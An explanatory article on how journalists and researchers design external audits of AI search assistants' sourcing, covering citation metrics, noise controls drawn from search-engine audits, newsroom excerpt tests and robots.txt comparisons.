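# Designing External Audits of How AI Search Assistants Use Sources

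## How AI search assistants use sources and what an outsider can measure

An AI search assistant answers questions in prose using web search and shows some of the pages it used. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and the AI Overviews on Google's search results pages. An assistant's sourcing behaviour is which sources it picks, how it credits and links them, and whether they support what it says. The companies publish little about their products' sourcing behaviour, so journalists and academic researchers test it from outside. In such a test, called an external audit, people without access to a product's internals submit a fixed list of questions (the question set), save the answers and score them.

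Many of these audits concern news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% of people call AI their main source. The University of Oxford, where the institute is based, says the figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the 27 markets where the institute asked about clicking, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. These figures are rounded and self-reported, but they suggest that roughly half or more of chatbot news users do not regularly click through and so rely on what the assistant displays about a source.

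### From question to cited answer

In an invented example, the ferry to the island of Ellery has stopped running, and a reader asks an assistant why it stopped, when it will be back and who is paying for the repair.

The model behind the assistant either issues a search or answers from what it learned in training. According to OpenAI's documentation for programmers, the model makes this choice, and models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four companies' models through their APIs (the interfaces for programmers). GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The instructions that a company attaches to its model explain part of such gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 634 searches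 to 478 when the researchers gave it GPT-5.3-chat's instructions. The prompts were general, and questions about recent events should trigger a search more often than most. Google's AI Overviews may not appear at all for current events or breaking stories, according to the company's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025).

It is hard to tell from an answer alone whether the assistant searched the web. An answer without links may come from the model's training, or from a search whose results the assistant did not cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined the logs and answers of about 14,000 responses from March and April 2025. Of these, 15.6% had no website visit in the log, while 30% had no citation, so at least one response in seven drew on a search log with website visits but cited none of the pages. Newer products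 have replaced those models, but an auditor who sees only an answer without links still can't tell whether the assistant searched.

If the model searches, it writes its own queries. For the ferry, it might try "Ellery ferry suspended" and, after seeing the results, "Ellery ferry hull inspection". Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". In conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from 2 for Claude to 4 for Grok. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may also use a saved memory or an approximate location when writing a query. This is one reason two people can receive different sources. Auditors can often recover the queries through an API. Google's API returns them with the answer, and OpenAI's does so "usually (but not always)".

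The queries go to a search index. In AWS's *Web Search*, Amazon's version of the tool for developers, the index returns a title, an address and a short excerpt for each result, and the model can rewrite its query and try again. No index holds the whole web. A site is eligible for ChatGPT's results only if it allows OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages. An auditor who counts citations will record zero for the local paper, the Ellery Courier, whether the paper blocks that crawler or is ranked too low to be cited.

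Retrieval also accounts for most wrong answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports in February 2026 and traced over 70% of the errors to retrieval. When a model found the right page, it almost always extracted the right answer.

The assistant then selects from the search results and cites only a small part of them. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that a search through the ChatGPT API returned 37.38 pages on average, of which the answer cited 3.22. This comparison was possible because OpenAI's API reports both the pages returned and the pages cited. Gemini's API links passages of the answer to sources but doesn't separately list what the search returned. According to *Citations*,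 xAI's help page for the Grok API, the API can list every source the model encountered, though the answer may not use all of them. Such lists may be incomplete. Strauss and colleagues could not find 7% of the citations by OpenAI's GPT-4o models in the search logs, and suspected that OpenAI had trimmed the logs.

Outsiders cannot observe how an assistant writes its answer. The assistant may use nothing from a page in the log, and Amani and colleagues traced some claims to search results that the answer did not cite. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) therefore measures how often an assistant selects a page separately from how much the page appears to influence the answer. The display of links is the only step that every user sees, and most of what audits can measure about the consumer products starts there. An API exposes more of the earlier steps, but its answers can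 differ from those on the website.

### Six outcomes in one answer

Suppose the assistant now answers the ferry question in four sentences. It first says that the ferry stopped on 3 March after inspectors found cracks in the hull, and links to a national news site. It then says that the ferry will be back within three weeks, and links to the operator's notice. Next, it says that a replacement boat runs twice a day, and links to the county's timetable. Finally, it says that its search found no report of who will pay.

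Suppose also that the Ellery Courier broke the story and the national site rewrote it, that the operator's notice reads "at least three weeks", that the timetable link leads to an error page, and that nobody has published anything about the bill.

| Outcome | What the auditor checks | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Which sites the answer cites, and which available ones it leaves out | National site, operator, county; no local paper |
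| Credit | Whether the answer names or links the original publisher | Fails |
| Working links | Whether each address opens the intended page | Two of three |
| Support | Whether each page bears out the sentence beside it | Cracks yes, three weeks no, replacement boat unknown |
| Kind of site | How the sites fall into types | One news site, two official sites |
| Admission | Whether the answer discloses that the search found nothing | Passes |

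Two of the rows describe the answer without grading it. To count the absent local paper as a fault, the auditor has to state a standard, such as the results of a conventional search engine. One outcome can also affect another, since the dead link makes the claim about the replacement boat impossible to check. An auditor can score that claim as unsupported or as missing data, and the choice changes the totals.

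Published audits cover different parts of the table. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) examined the choice and kind of sources. They asked three models for recent articles on 24 topics, reduced each link to its website, and compared the results with Google News. GPT-4o-Mini produced 11.12 different outlets per topic, compared with 19.82 for Google News. This is evidence of a narrower selection, but it doesn't show whether any article supports a given claim.

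Suzgun and colleagues scored whether an answer was right and separately analysed whether the model cited the BBC article behind the question. A model can get the answer right from someone else's rewrite without crediting the original, as in the ferry example. Strauss and colleagues distinguished numbered citations with no source behind them, which are useless to a reader, from addresses missing from the search log, which may still open a good page. Auditors also need to check each claim against its source, because one page can support the first half of a sentence and contradict the second.

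Sorting sites into types involves judgement. *NewsBench* (2026) uses six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial content and informal) and a separate flag for state-controlled media. It lists Al Jazeera as an example of state-controlled media, along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, and an auditor who judged editorial independence differently could get a different score from the same citations. *NewsBench* also excludes answers without sources from its source-quality score. This is reasonable for a measure of quality, but it can make an assistant that rarely cites sources look better than it should. The Gemini models that Strauss and colleagues studied gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers, so a score calculated this way would reflect only the other 8%.

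A company may explicitly promise the last outcome, admission. According to Amazon's documentation, the model should tell the user when the results do not support an answer. To test this promise, an auditor needs questions that no available page answers.

Figures that combine different sourcing problems hide these differences. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported on a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, in which 45% of answers had significant issues of some kind, 31% had sourcing problems and 20% had accuracy issues. The article separates sourcing from accuracy, but its 31% figure covers every kind of sourcing problem. From that figure alone, a reader cannot tell how many answers lacked a credit and how many cited a page that contradicted them, and a company would have to fix these two problems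 in different ways.

### Which links count as shown

Even "the sources shown" needs a definition, because an AI Overview has both links inside the text and a separate panel of sources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted an average of 5.79 websites per overview in the panel and 4.92 in the inline links. Every website linked inline also appeared in the panel, which listed about 18% more websites. An audit that recorded inline links in spring and the panel in autumn would therefore report an increase even if the overviews had not changed.

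ChatGPT has a similar division. Its answers include citations, and a Sources button opens a list of the cited pages together with "other relevant links". An auditor studying how sources are credited would probably want only the citations, since a link that the answer never cites gives the reader little information about where a statement came from. The longer list is defensible for a study of which publishers gain exposure.

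The layers also change. In May 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced new ways of showing links in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's more conversational search product. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, describes one of them as a section called "explore new angles" at the end of many answers. An auditor has to decide whether to count links in that section. The auditor also has to name the exact product studied, because Google expects AI Mode and AI Overviews to show different links for the same query.

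### From answers to numbers

The target quantity is the number an audit tries to estimate. For the ferry's island, it might be the share of answers with at least one inline link that does not open, when the logged-out ChatGPT website is given questions that residents asked about local news in November 2026. Changing any part of this definition can change the result. For example, if every answer has three links and one of them is dead, 100% of answers contain a broken link, but 33% of links are broken.

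The basic unit of data is the run, which is one submission of one question to one assistant, with any answer it returns. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues submitted 117 questions three times under each of five conditions, for a total of 1,755 runs. Only 1,536 produced a response. Nearly all the rest were Google searches for which the researchers could not recover an AI Overview, so their results for AI Overviews apply only to searches where one appeared.

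Two measures describe how visible a website *d* is in a sample of answers. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, defines them as follows:

$$\text{citation share of } d = \frac{\text{citations to } d}{\text{all citations in the sample}}$$

$$\text{citation prevalence of } d = \frac{\text{answers that cite } d \text{ at least once}}{\text{all answers in the sample}}$$

Suppose three runs of the ferry question return these citations:

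| | Courier | Operator | National site | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Citation share | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Citation prevalence | 33% | 100% | 67% | |

The Courier has the highest citation share, although two of the three answers never mention it, and the operator has the highest prevalence. Prevalence is the better measure of how many readers could have seen the Courier, because a single answer that cites a site repeatedly can inflate that site's citation share. Answers without citations count in the denominator of prevalence but don't affect citation share.

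A third measure, Jaccard overlap, compares two answers. If *A* and *B* are their sets of sources, it is the number of sources in common divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Answers 1 and 2 share one of the three websites they cite between them, an overlap of 0.33, and so do answers 1 and 3. Answers 2 and 3 cite the same two websites and score 1. If the auditor counts individual pages instead, and the national site's three citations go to three different articles, answers 2 and 3 share only one of four pages, the operator's notice, and their overlap falls to 0.25. When neither answer cites anything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the auditor needs a rule for that case before collecting data.

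These measures are all estimates from a sample, and another sample would give different values, partly because assistants vary their answers to identical requests. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance in the sample, so a biased question set or a careless scorer can shift the whole range without widening it.

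In Sielinski's example of 200 queries about running gear on OpenAI's SearchGPT, Tom's Guide had a citation share of about 9.5% (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (interval 4.0% to 8.0%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski concludes that the data do not establish a lead for Tom's Guide. An interval for the difference between the shares is a better check, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is distinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the two shares as independent, puts the difference at 3.5 percentage points, give or take 4. That range narrowly includes zero, so Sielinski's conclusion still holds.

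## What audits of search engines taught

Researchers had been auditing search engines for about a decade when the first AI search assistants appeared. They had faced a similar problem, since two people could type the same words into a search engine and get different results, and nobody outside the company could see why. Much of what they learned applies to assistants, but some of their methods rely on a ranked list of links, which an assistant's answer doesn't have.

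### Five designs

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) took the word "audit" from field experiments on discrimination, which US government economists developed in the 1970s to study housing. In a common version, researchers send employers résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha. The researchers assign the names to employers at random, so a consistent difference in the replies is evidence that the name caused it. Sandvig and colleagues proposed five ways to audit an online platform.

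| Design | What the auditor does | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's program | Which rules the company wrote | What the rules do with real data |
| Survey of users | Asks people what they searched for and saw, or collects records of it | What happens in ordinary use | Why two groups saw different things |
| Scraping | Has a program send many requests and save the results | What the platform returns to those requests | What real users see, or why |
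| Sock puppets | Creates artificial users that differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the results | How many real people it affects |
| Recruited users | Has people run set searches and hand over the results | How results differ between real accounts | Which of the users' many differences is responsible |

Code audits have a precedent. In 1984 US regulators made the airlines that ran reservation systems disclose how those systems ordered flights, after American Airlines used its system, SABRE, to favour its own. But Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much today, because results also depend on the data it processes. Programmers who read the published part of Reddit's ranking code still disagreed about what it did. An auditor would probably learn even less from an assistant's code, because the assistant's behaviour comes largely from a trained model.

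Survey respondents misremember or misreport what they did. Software that saves the page on a participant's screen avoids this problem, but it can't show why the page looked as it did. Sandvig and colleagues favoured recruited users, partly because automated access to a website carried legal risks in the United States. Search-engine researchers have still used sock puppets, which are programs that pose as users, and one early study combined them with recruited users.

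### Separating noise from personalization

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) examined how much Google tailored its results to the user. This was hard to measure because identical searches can return different results for reasons unrelated to the user. Google updates its index, its data centres can hold different versions of it, and the company tests changes on some searches. An earlier search can also affect the next one. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, the second set of results included pages about shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after 10 minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

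They also sent each search from all accounts at the same moment, to the same Google address and, unless they were testing location, from neighbouring internet addresses. To measure the noise that remained, they used a twin control, a pair of identical requests sent together. In an invented test of whether location changes the results of a search for the Ellery ferry, it would work as follows:

1. Set up accounts A and A′ on the mainland, identical in every respect, and account B on the island, different only in location.
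2. Send the same search from all three at the same moment.
3. Compare A with A′. Nothing about the user differs, so any difference is noise.
4. Compare A with B. This difference contains the noise and any effect of location.
5. Subtract the first difference from the second.

If *D* is the number of results on which two lists disagree, the estimate is

$$\text{effect of location} \approx D(A,B) - D(A,A')$$

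Suppose A and its twin A′ disagree on two results in ten, while A and B, which is on the island, disagree on five. Location then accounts for about three of those five differences, but an auditor without a twin would have attributed all five to it. The twins might agree by chance on any one search, so the auditor needs to average over many. The subtraction also assumes that B's results are as noisy as A's, which the auditor could check by giving B a twin on the island.

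Hannak and colleagues first had 200 people, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, run 80 searches each while logged in to Google. Two new accounts ran every search at the same time. The share of results that differed between a recruit and the new accounts was on average 11.7 percentage points higher than the share that differed between the two new accounts. This is a lower bound, because the recruits used a type of connection on which Google disabled some personalization. Personalization also varied widely between searches, with shop names such as "gap" among the most personalized and "what is gout" among the least.

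The recruits differed in too many ways for the researchers to identify what caused the personalization, so the researchers turned to sock puppets, which ran 120 searches a day for a week. Location changed the results, and logging in changed their order. Age, gender, browser and a simulated history of searches or website visits had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from noise. The finding about history is weaker than the others because a week of artificial activity poorly imitates years of real use.

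Nine of the 22 computers that the researchers rented in Virginia received British search results, probably because a database had placed their internet addresses in the wrong country. If one sock puppet had used such a computer and its comparison account had not, the researchers could have mistaken the resulting differences for an effect of age or gender.

Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015), in *Location, Location, Location*, examined location more closely. They ran 240 searches on Google's mobile site using the coordinates of 59 places: 22 US states, 22 counties in Ohio and 15 voting districts within one Ohio county. They sent every search twice simultaneously from each place to measure noise. For local searches such as "bank" or "hospital", 18% to 34% of results varied with location, and the differences grew with distance. For politicians' names and controversial topics such as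 gay marriage, the differences were too close to the noise to attribute to location.

The noise also varied by search term. Results from identical searches differed more for generic words such as "school" than for brands such as "Starbucks", so an auditor who measured noise on brands and then tested generic words would overestimate the effect of location.

Auditors have to justify their choice of searches, partly because it can change the result. Half of the 240 searches were politicians' names, so averaging over the whole set would have made location look less important than averaging over only the local searches. Hannak and colleagues took most of their searches from Google's annual list of popular searches, which by definition affect many people. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), an audit of Google before the 2022 US midterm elections, started from related terms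 in Google Trends, the company's public record of search interest. The researchers removed candidates' names and place names so that the searches would work anywhere, then filled the gaps with searches that eligible voters had written, for a total of 161.

### Variation without personalization

Search results can vary even when the users are identical. For *The Matter of Chance*, Urman and colleagues (2021) used 200 automated browsers to submit four searches, such as "joe biden" and "us elections", to Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Baidu and Yandex during the 2020 US presidential primaries. The browsers searched at the same time and had no personal history, but those using the same engine still received different results. Chance therefore affected which sources a voter saw. Urman and colleagues doubted that a single control is enough to measure this noise.

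DuckDuckGo, a Google competitor, treated variation in search results as evidence of personalization. In June 2018 it had 87 US adults search Google for "gun control", "immigration" and "vaccinations" at the same time, and found significant differences in their results. Google disputed the interpretation, according to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating 'filter bubble'*. The differences between participants cannot settle whether Google personalized the results unless we also know how much the results of identical searches would have differed.

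Without twins, an auditor can still set an upper limit on personalization. Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2019), in *What did you see?*, did this with search results that volunteers donated before the 2017 German federal election. The news site Spiegel Online publicized a browser plug-in, which volunteers installed 4,384 times. Several times a day, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the first page of results to the researchers.

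On average, two volunteers' results for the same politician differed by fewer than two links in ten, and their results for the same party by at most four. Personalization can explain at most these differences, which also include noise and regional variation. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and 16 names are a small part of what people search for before an election, but the differences are small enough to count against strong personalization of these searches.

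The project also shows what can go wrong when thousands of people run an auditor's software. An early version of the plug-in gave all its Firefox users the same identifier, and Krafft and colleagues had to discard 34% of the donated links from Google searches. The automatic searches also visibly raised the search interest that Google Trends showed for two of the politicians. The researchers thought any effect on the search results was negligible but could not prove it.

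### What people are shown and what they choose

Much of this research responded to the idea of the "filter bubble", in which personalization mostly shows people what they already agree with. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018) had 187 people install a browser extension that saved their Google results. The researchers scored each website by who shared links to it on Twitter, from −1 (only registered Democrats) to 1 (only registered Republicans). They found little evidence of a filter bubble.

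A later study by an overlapping team also recorded what people did with their results. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, distinguished exposure (the links Google displayed), follows (the displayed links people then visited) and overall engagement (everything they visited on the web). For each, the researchers calculated a partisan gap, the average score of the news that strong Republicans saw or visited minus the average for strong Democrats.

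| Partisan gap | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The exposure figures cover 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020. The version *Nature* published in 2023 had slightly smaller samples of 275 and 418, according to Stening's *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (2023).

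In both years the gap was smallest for what Google displayed and largest for what people visited overall. Participants' demographics and search terms largely explained the small gap in exposure. Google therefore seems to have added little partisan sorting, at least for people willing to install the extension. An auditor with only browsing histories would have seen the largest gap and might have wrongly attributed it to the search engine. An auditor using sock puppets would have avoided that mistake but could not have shown how differently people behave once they have their results.

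### Bias compared with what?

Calling search results biased implies a comparison with unbiased results. The scores Robertson and colleagues report for three news organizations can illustrate how much depends on that comparison: −0.260 for The New York Times, −0.234 for The Washington Post and 0.608 for Fox News. Suppose a search engine returns five articles about an election, and its index contains 20 that would have been equally relevant.

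| | New York Times | Washington Post | Fox News | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on the results page | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.076 |
| Relevant articles in the index | 10 | 8 | 2 | −0.163 |

The results page leans towards sites that Democrats share when compared with zero, but towards sites that Republicans share, by 0.087, when compared with the articles in the index. Fox News published a tenth of the relevant articles and received a fifth of the places on the page. Both calculations are correct, so a critic from either party could cite one of them as evidence of bias.

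The two baselines suit different questions. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of the engine's selection should compare the page with the available articles, although outsiders can rarely list them all. Zero is simpler and may suit a study of what readers see, but it is not a neutral point. Robertson and colleagues point out that a score of zero means only that equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans on Twitter shared the site.

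Position on the page raises the same problem. Robertson and colleagues found in the 2018 study that results near the bottom of Google's pages leaned further left than those near the top, so giving more weight to the top results moved the average to the right. The weighted average estimates the lean of what people are likely to notice, since top results get more clicks, while the unweighted average counts every link equally.

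Auditors can also use another product as the baseline, as Minici and colleagues did with Google News, but that product is itself selective. Sandvig and colleagues noted that algorithms have no agreed equivalent of an accounting standard. Auditors can therefore choose the baseline before they collect data and publish the underlying counts, so that readers who prefer another baseline can redo the calculation.

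### What changes with a written answer

Measuring noise is even more important for assistants. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 responses from the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions that call for a list, such as a request for board games. Two answers from the same assistant to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. With so much variation, one pair of twins says little. The researchers instead compared all pairs of repeated answers, and when they compared two assistants, A and B, they measured the noise in both:

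$$P_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_{AA} + \bar{s}_{BB}) - \bar{s}_{AB}$$

$\bar{s}_{AA}$ is the average similarity between repeated answers from A, $\bar{s}_{BB}$ is the same for B, and $\bar{s}_{AB}$ is the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. A result of zero means switching assistants changes the answer no more than asking the same one again. The average result was 0.18, on a scale where identical lists have a similarity of 1. The same formula can compare two locations or two kinds of account. Other auditors have used simple twin controls on ChatGPT and Gemini.

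Measures based on rank are harder to transfer to written answers. A conventional results page has about ten links in order, so an auditor can count changes of position or give the top links more weight. In a written answer, the number of links varies, and the first one may support a minor detail. Jaccard overlap still works because it ignores order, but an auditor who wants to measure prominence has to define it, perhaps as the number of sentences that a source supports.

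Hannak and colleagues could send Google the same words from every account, but an auditor of an assistant controls only the question, because the assistant writes its own search queries. Answers can differ even when the queries are identical. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, when two ChatGPT answers came from the same query and cited the same websites, the average similarity of their lists was only 0.82.

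Question sets also need a new justification, because people may ask an assistant things they would not type into a search engine. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) therefore took its questions about politics and health from a collection of real exchanges with assistants. Sending requests simultaneously remains useful, especially for news. Waiting 11 minutes between successive requests may not be enough to keep one from affecting the next, since ChatGPT can use saved memories when it searches. Logged-out sessions or new accounts are safer.

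Assistants also change how much of what people see results from their own choices. In the Google studies, people chose the search terms, which helped to explain the differences in what they saw. An assistant makes part of that choice for them. If a Democrat and a Republican ask the same question and the assistant searches for different things, their wording cannot explain the difference. Auditors should therefore record the assistant's queries wherever the product reveals them. Clicks are also harder to interpret than on a results page, where a person who ignores a link has usually not read the article. An assistant's user may ignore a link after reading a summary of the article in the answer.

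## Newsroom tests with a known right answer

An auditor can ask an assistant about a published article and score the answer against the article's headline, publisher, date and URL. With this method, the auditor doesn't have to decide what an unbiased selection of sources would look like.

Some auditors paste in a passage and ask where it comes from. Others ask about the events, then check whether the answer matches the article and credits its publisher. The second method is closer to how people use these assistants, but the right answer is less certain. When Suzgun and colleagues asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%. An answer based on the English sources counted as an error, although the scoring doesn't establish which figure is true.

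### The excerpt test

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism have run the pasted-passage test twice and published the results in the Columbia Journalism Review. For *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), they gave ChatGPT 200 quotes from 20 publishers. Its answers were partly or entirely wrong for 153 of the quotes, and it gave a warning that it might be unable to answer accurately only seven times.

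In February 2025 they extended the test to eight products: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Grok 3. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which appeared that March, describes the procedure:

1. Choose 20 news publishers, including some that block AI companies' crawlers, some that license content to the companies and some that are suing them.
2. Pick ten articles from each publisher at random, and select an excerpt from each by hand.
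3. Use only excerpts for which Google returns the original article in its first three results.
4. Give each excerpt to each assistant once, and ask for the article's headline, publisher, date and address.
5. Check by hand whether the article, publisher and address are right.

This made 1,600 queries. The researchers used six labels, illustrated here with an imaginary excerpt from the Ellery Courier's report on the ferry.

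| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Article, publisher and address all right | Names the report and the Courier, with the right link |
| Correct but incomplete | Some right, the rest missing | Names both but gives no link |
| Partially incorrect | Some right, others wrong | Names both, but the link leads to an error page |
| Completely incorrect | All three wrong or missing | Credits a different article on the national site |
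| Not provided | No information | Says it could not find the article |
| Crawler blocked | The publisher bars the assistant's crawler | The Courier blocks this assistant |

"Crawler blocked" is the only label that describes the publisher rather than the answer. An auditor who records it in a separate column can see how often an assistant correctly identifies articles from publishers that block its crawler.

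Overall, the assistants answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times. Even when they identified the right article, the assistants often failed to link to it. In Grok 3's answers to 200 prompts, 154 citations led to error pages, and Grok 2 tended to link to publishers' homepages.

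ChatGPT gave fewer wrong answers in the later test than the 153 it gave in 2024, but this is not good evidence of improvement because only the 2024 test scored the publication date.

The error rate also depends on how often an assistant declines to answer. Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more excerpts right than the free ones but also more wrong, mainly because they gave definite answers where they could have declined. For example, a free version might get 80 of 200 excerpts right and 70 wrong, and decline 50, while the paid version gets 95 right and 95 wrong, and declines 10. The paid version's error rate would be much higher as a share of all queries (47.5% against 35%), but only slightly higher as a share of the queries answered (50% against 47%). An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by reporting right, wrong and declined answers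 separately.

### Ability and default behaviour

The excerpt test measures whether an assistant can identify a source on request, not whether it credits sources without being asked. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) examined this at McGill University using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Bridgman and Owen first asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For stories from before a model's training cutoff, 74% of answers showed at least partial knowledge, and 92% of those gave no source of any kind. This is weak evidence about sourcing behaviour, because a model answering from its training has no search results to cite. They also could not determine whether the knowledge came from Canadian newspapers, wire services or Wikipedia.

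Stories from after the cutoff served as a control, since the models could not have learned about them in training. OpenAI's cheaper model still gave substantive answers for 72% of these stories, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. A substantive answer therefore does not prove that a model learned about an event.

Bridgman and Owen then tested the companies' cheaper models with search turned on, using 140 articles from seven Canadian outlets, all published after the models were trained. For each article, they wrote a general question about the topic, a question that mentioned details from the article, and a question that named the outlet. They asked every question with and without the words "Please cite your sources", which produced 3,360 answers.

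When the question was general and did not ask for sources, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When the question named the outlet and asked for sources, the share of answers that named it ranged from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude.

A contrast like this can distinguish what an assistant is able to do from what it does by default. If it can name its source on request, inability doesn't explain why it usually leaves the name out. Bridgman and Owen conclude that the gap is a design choice that the companies could change.

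Their figures don't quite isolate the effect of that choice. The 28% counts any Canadian source, while the 74% to 97% counts only the outlet that published the article. On this stricter measure, the default rates were 1% to 16%, so the gap is larger than it looks. But the version of the question that requested sources also named the outlet, and an assistant asked about "the Toronto Star's recent reporting" can repeat the name without finding the article. Comparing the general question with and without the request for sources would be a fairer test.

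An assistant can't produce a link by repeating the question, so links are better evidence of ability. The table shows the share of answers that linked to a Canadian news site.

| Model | General question, no request for sources | Outlet named, sources requested |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% |

ChatGPT and Grok could evidently link to Canadian sites much more often than they did by default, but Claude and Gemini linked about as often either way. These figures include links to any of 76 Canadian news sites, even competitors of the original publisher. They also include links in the data that accompany an API answer, which a reader might never see.

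The linking rates may apply only to the cheaper models. Bridgman and Owen collected 407 answers from more expensive models and reported no significant differences, but their test of Canadian links gave a p-value below 0.001. If the two groups of models linked at the same rate, a difference that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such samples.

### Answers that cite a copy

The right answer is harder to define when an article appears on several sites. For three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies, republished by agreement on other sites, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. In the 2024 test, ChatGPT attributed a New York Times piece about an endangered whale species to DMS Retail, a website that had plagiarized all of it. When Bridgman and Owen tried a few questions on Claude's website, Claude found facts from the Toronto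 Star's reporting on a cancelled condo project but credited Toronto Life.

Whether an answer that links to a copy of an article counts as correct depends on what the audit measures. A reader can check a quotation just as well against a syndicated copy, but the original publisher loses the visit. A plagiarized copy may contain the same words, but the link sends readers to a site that did none of the reporting. An auditor could record whether each link leads to the original, a licensed copy, an unauthorized copy, a rewrite or an error page, and then calculate one score for how well the links serve readers and another for how well they serve publishers. The auditor would need to search for copies of every article, because a scorer who doesn't recognize a syndicated copy might mark it as the wrong article.

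### What robots.txt can show

Copies also complicate tests of whether AI companies respect robots.txt, a public file where a website's owner states which crawlers may visit. The file has no legal force of its own, but many companies promise to follow it. It seems a convenient variable for an audit because anyone can check which publishers block which assistants.

The Tow Center's researchers expected assistants to identify articles their crawlers could visit and to decline the rest. But Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten from National Geographic, which blocked Perplexity's crawlers and kept the articles behind a paywall. Assistants also failed to identify articles their crawlers could visit. Copilot declined most often, although no publisher in the study blocked its crawler. ChatGPT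 identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, which allowed OpenAI's search crawler and whose owner had a content deal with OpenAI.

CJR suggested that Perplexity may have disregarded National Geographic's crawler preferences, but acknowledged that the information could have come from other public pages. ChatGPT, for example, cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler. The test cannot distinguish between the two explanations for Perplexity's result.

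The BBC restricts AI crawlers, and in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited it but correctly answered 90% of questions drawn from its reports. Some of those answers needed no web page, since the questions were multiple choice and models without search got 51% to 61% of the US and Canadian ones right. The model probably found much of the rest on other sites.

Bridgman and Owen found that answers to general questions covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled articles 64% of the time, compared with 70% for free ones. They attribute most of the coverage of paywalled articles to free versions elsewhere, although some answers cited paywalled URLs directly.

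Comparing publishers that block a crawler with publishers that allow it has another weakness. Publishers choose whether to block, so those that do may differ from the rest in size, subject or number of syndicated copies. An outsider also can't see whether a publisher uses blocking tools beyond robots.txt. At a minimum, an auditor should save each publisher's robots.txt file on the day of the test and check the rule for the relevant crawler, because some companies, such as OpenAI, have several.

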